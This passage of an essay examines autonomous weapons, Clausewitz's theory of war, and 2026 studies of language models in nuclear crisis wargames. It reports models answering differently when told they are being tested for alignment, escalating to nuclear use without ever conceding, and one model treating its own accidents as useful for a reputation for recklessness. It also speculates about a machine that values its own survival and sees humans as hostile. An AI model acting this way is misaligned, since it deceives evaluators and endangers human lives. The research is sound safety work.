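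People also change their minds, and a delegate that is out of contact keeps doing what they used to want. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippine jungle until 1974, 29 years after Japan surrendered. He stopped when his former commanding officer flew out and relieved him of his orders. Onoda's war no longer expressed the will of any government. The same is true of a drone that keeps attacking for two hours after a ceasefire, and the drone may be unable to recognise an officer with the authority to stop it.

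### War without risk

A second view is that delegation removes the risk and sacrifice that give the contest its meaning. French military law requires "a spirit of sacrifice, which may include the ultimate sacrifice" from every soldier. The French Ministry of Defence's committee counts honour and self-sacrifice among the values that hold the armed forces together, and fears that giving machines the task of opening fire could cause an identity crisis in the ranks.

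The committee warns that armies may overuse partially autonomous weapons precisely because they reduce the danger to soldiers, but it counts that protection as a benefit and does not treat danger as good in itself. That seems right. Soldiers admire a comrade who dies to save his unit, but they would not admire an officer who sent him to his death when a robot could have done the job.

The legal philosopher Paul Kahn made a more radical argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Soldiers on both sides are mostly innocent people whom their governments have sent to fight. Kahn thinks they may kill each other because each threatens the other, so that killing in war is a kind of mutual self-defence. If one side can kill without risk to itself, that justification no longer holds. Its use of force then looks like police work, and the police may use force only against people who have done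 something wrong.

Kahn was writing after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, in which Serbian forces killed no allied airmen in 78 days of bombing. Slobodan Milošević eventually gave in and withdrew his troops from Kosovo, which suggests that war can be a contest of wills even when one side fights at almost no risk. Kahn's argument also puts too much weight on whether the person who fires is in danger. A drone operator who kills a soldier shelling a town is defending the people in it, even though the operator is safe.

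The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more concerned about what remote and automated killing does to the people who carry it out. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), which she wrote with Neil Renic, argues that autonomous weapons make killing systematic by turning people into objects to process, and that this weakens the moral restraint of those who use the weapons. A technician who monitors a queue has less reason to ask for the war to stop than a pilot who hates what he is doing.

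Clausewitz's remark about cost gives a way to see what cheap machines do to the contest. If a government fights until its costs equal the value it places on the object, it will hold out for:

months = value of the object ÷ cost per month

The table applies this to two countries that are fighting over an island. All the numbers are invented.

| | Value of the island | Cost per month | Months it will fight |
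|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, with soldiers | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Country B, with soldiers | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Country A, with machines | 60 | 2 | 30 |

When both sides use soldiers, country B outlasts country A because B cares much more about the island. Once A replaces its soldiers with machines, it can fight three times as long as B, although it wants the island no more than before. The two sides are still in a contest, but the outcome now depends more on their resources than on how much they care.

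A government in A's position can also start wars its citizens would not have thought worth a single life. This is a serious objection to riskless war, and it also applies to remotely piloted drones. B may try to restore the balance by making A's civilians suffer, since it can no longer reach A's soldiers.

### Machines that choose strategy

Compagnoni defends a third view, that machines could change war's nature if they became conscious and far more intelligent than people. He accepts that existing AI has not done so. He then considers what would happen to each element of Clausewitz's trinity.

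Chance would matter less, because a superintelligent commander would predict events better and recover from surprises almost at once. But it still couldn't predict perfectly, since small errors grow in a system as complicated as a war. Policy would have less influence if people relied on an intelligent but unconscious machine that had to answer attacks instantly. They could program political limits beforehand, but would find it hard to adjust them once the fighting began. Compagnoni expected passion to disappear first, and was surprised to conclude that it might be the only constant. A machine that valued its own existence highly might constantly feel something like fear and treat any human activity as hostile.

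In Compagnoni's view, a machine that attacked people without a freely chosen purpose would not be waging war. He calls such an attack an unnatural disaster. Even a machine with its own purposes might not count as an enemy in the ordinary sense, because war requires some shared understanding of what each side wants. People do not wage war on cats, and a superintelligence might see people much as people see cats.

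All this is speculation, as Compagnoni says. Part of Alloui-Cros's reply has weakened because it depended on AI being unable to make complex decisions, and language models can now play out whole crises with plausible reasoning. His point that people choose whether to give such systems any authority still holds. For the foreseeable future, the more likely danger is that unconscious machines with delegated power will displace human decisions, which they can do without a will of their own.

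### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave a practical reason to expect judgment to remain human. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they treat AI as a technology that makes prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as where a launcher will go next, and by judgment they mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Easier prediction increases the demand for the things used with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. They therefore expect armies with AI to depend more on good data and human judgment, and their enemies to attack both.

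Lindsay took the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Commercial AI works well because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and courts that enforce the rules. In war, information is poor, major battles are rare and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. Armies that want AI to work will need procedures, technicians and managers to support it, which will make their organisations more complicated.

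His best example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that its software would have to work the first time, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. The programmers would have to assume things about enemy missiles that the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and the navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

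Some of Lindsay's scepticism is out of date. He joked that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be, but with Maven's help American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day. The strike on the school in Minab better supports his scepticism, since the system depended on records that people had failed to update. But the need for human judgment does not guarantee that anyone will supply it. An army can run its software on judgments that somebody made a year earlier, and may not notice how badly they fit until after it has acted on them.

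### Machines fighting machines

Suppose two countries send only drones and robot ships to fight over an empty stretch of sea, with nobody aboard or nearby. This is an ordinary naval battle if machines merely extend their makers' wills, but it is closer to a sport if war requires risk and sacrifice.

In Compagnoni's extreme case, two perfectly rational machine commanders might calculate who would win, agree on the answer, and each destroy the forces it would have lost. That would be the war by algebra that Clausewitz thought impossible. Compagnoni compares it to a *Star Trek* episode in which computers simulate attacks between two planets and the people counted as casualties report to be killed.

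Such a battle settles something only if the losing government accepts the result. That government has lost some machines, but nothing has yet forced it to give up the sea. People have tried to settle wars through substitutes before, but an agreement to accept the result needs some force to back it. In the biblical story of David and Goliath, the Philistines promise to become Israel's servants if their champion loses, but they run away when he does.

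A battle between machines usually compels the loser to yield because of what the winner can do afterwards. A country that has lost its fleet or air defences may face blockade or bombing. Its government gives in to protect its people, so the contest is still about human loss, which using machines has postponed. If neither country could ever threaten anything except the other's machines, the loser would have little reason to yield until it ran out of money. Such a conflict might be much better than war, but it would be hard to call it war in Clausewitz's sense.

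### Surrendering to a machine

In February 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a small drone from the American battleship *Wisconsin*. They had learned that the ship's guns tended to fire after the drone appeared. They were surrendering to the crew who watched through its camera. Ukraine's armed forces have since published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone.

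If nobody is watching, even a weapon that recognised every raised hand could only hold fire. When soldiers surrender, they stop fighting, and the other side promises in return to spare them, feed them and treat their wounded. Only people can be bound by that promise, though software can transmit it. A machine could therefore accept a surrender as an envoy does, if an army had authorised it to and would send somebody to collect the prisoners.

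A larger surrender requires still more. The commander of a surrounded garrison will want to know when the shelling will stop, whether civilians can leave and who will look after his wounded. He may have to negotiate with somebody who can change the terms. If he faces only a weapon that is out of radio contact, he has nobody to ask or negotiate with.

This is a military problem as well as a legal one. A threat persuades an enemy to give in only if giving in ends the threat. Soldiers who believe the machines will kill them whatever they do have every reason to keep fighting. An army that uses weapons to which nobody can surrender therefore loses the means to compel its enemy, which Clausewitz considered the purpose of war, even though it can still destroy him. Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports the argument from will, because the war fails in its purpose when the human will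 is missing.

### Escalation before leaders decide

In the last case, an automated system takes a drastic step while leaders are still deciding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster, more automated warfare would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that some states might then delegate nuclear launches to AI. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of such decisions. The paper expresses doubt that all nuclear powers would respect this limit, especially a weaker state that was losing ground. It also acknowledges that AI might decide more rationally.

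The precedent is the Soviet "dead hand" system, meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. A leader can have a reason to bind himself like this, because the threat may be more convincing if the enemy knows that retaliation no longer depends on anyone's nerve. The leader has then delegated his will in a real sense, by deciding in advance and giving up the chance to reconsider.

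Each side in a crisis reads the other's actions as evidence of what it wants. If software launches an attack that the leaders had not chosen, the enemy will still take it as their choice and respond accordingly. In November 1979, somebody mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that American aircraft took off to meet the attack, and that built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes. If those aircraft had been autonomous weapons with permission to attack, they might have done so before the error was found.

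### Crisis simulations with language models

Several research groups have put language models in the position of a national leader or his adviser. In the newest experiment, reported in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they were to start a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and collected 12,800 answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

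The average answer was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, with a drop for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models before he added that sentence, and civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 afterwards. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but a defence ministry that tells a model it is being tested for safety may learn little about how the model will answer in a crisis.

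*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could make any move they could describe. At first they set their own aims and avoided war, and they did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the view that the will in such a game comes from whoever writes the instructions.

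*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task on a much larger scale. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options, two of which were a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The share of answers choosing either of these two ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect those countries' real policies.

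More worryingly, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues report that Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. If an enemy tried to infer a government's resolve from such advice, its conclusion would partly reflect chance. However, these were single multiple-choice questions, with no human answers for comparison.

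In June 2026, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* reported on a NATO wargame about the Arctic that explored using AI as the opponent. It concluded that future systems would have to represent leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture to behave more realistically. These factors do much to shape a real state's will.

The best-known simulation is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table gives the results by model.

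| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |

In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne reports that AI models played 21 games against each other and never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Payne writes that when the models were losing, they "escalated or died trying". After one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every open-ended game against the other models, but it escalated sharply when the scenario set a deadline. Because the deadlines varied with the scenario, other differences between the scenarios may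 explain part of that change.

That last result bears on the claim that machines cannot give in. If it held outside the game, a war led by such models might end only when one side was destroyed. But the game always ended with a winner, and people who play to win rarely resign while they still have moves. League and Dawson's players, who could write their own moves and began without an assigned aim, found ways out of the conflict. These results suggest that the models can produce a concession, but that whether they do depends heavily on the set-up.

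Payne's game also included accidents, which make it a rough model of a system that goes further than its leaders intend. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The side responsible knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action and could not reliably tell whether it was deliberate. At 10 per cent, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Accidents occurred in about 86 per cent of the games. Sometimes a model's reasoning treated its own accident as useful for building a reputation for recklessness.

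*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, objects that these accidents could only make things worse. Two of the three full nuclear wars happened because accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen, so the 14 per cent in the table overstates what that model intended. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect the absence of concessions, because no accident prevented a model from offering one.

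Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested showed some form of escalation. It was hard to predict and in rare cases went as far as nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, and Payne's have successors too.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Payne attributes it to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, blame training texts that contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the cause is the goals designers write into the game. They propose testing this in a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players get an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. Matlin (2026), in *Position*,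 offers a sensible rule for the meantime, which is to use open-ended wargames to look for faults in AI systems that influence decisions, and to keep the results of AI-run wargames out of real plans and crises unless an auditable safety case supports them.
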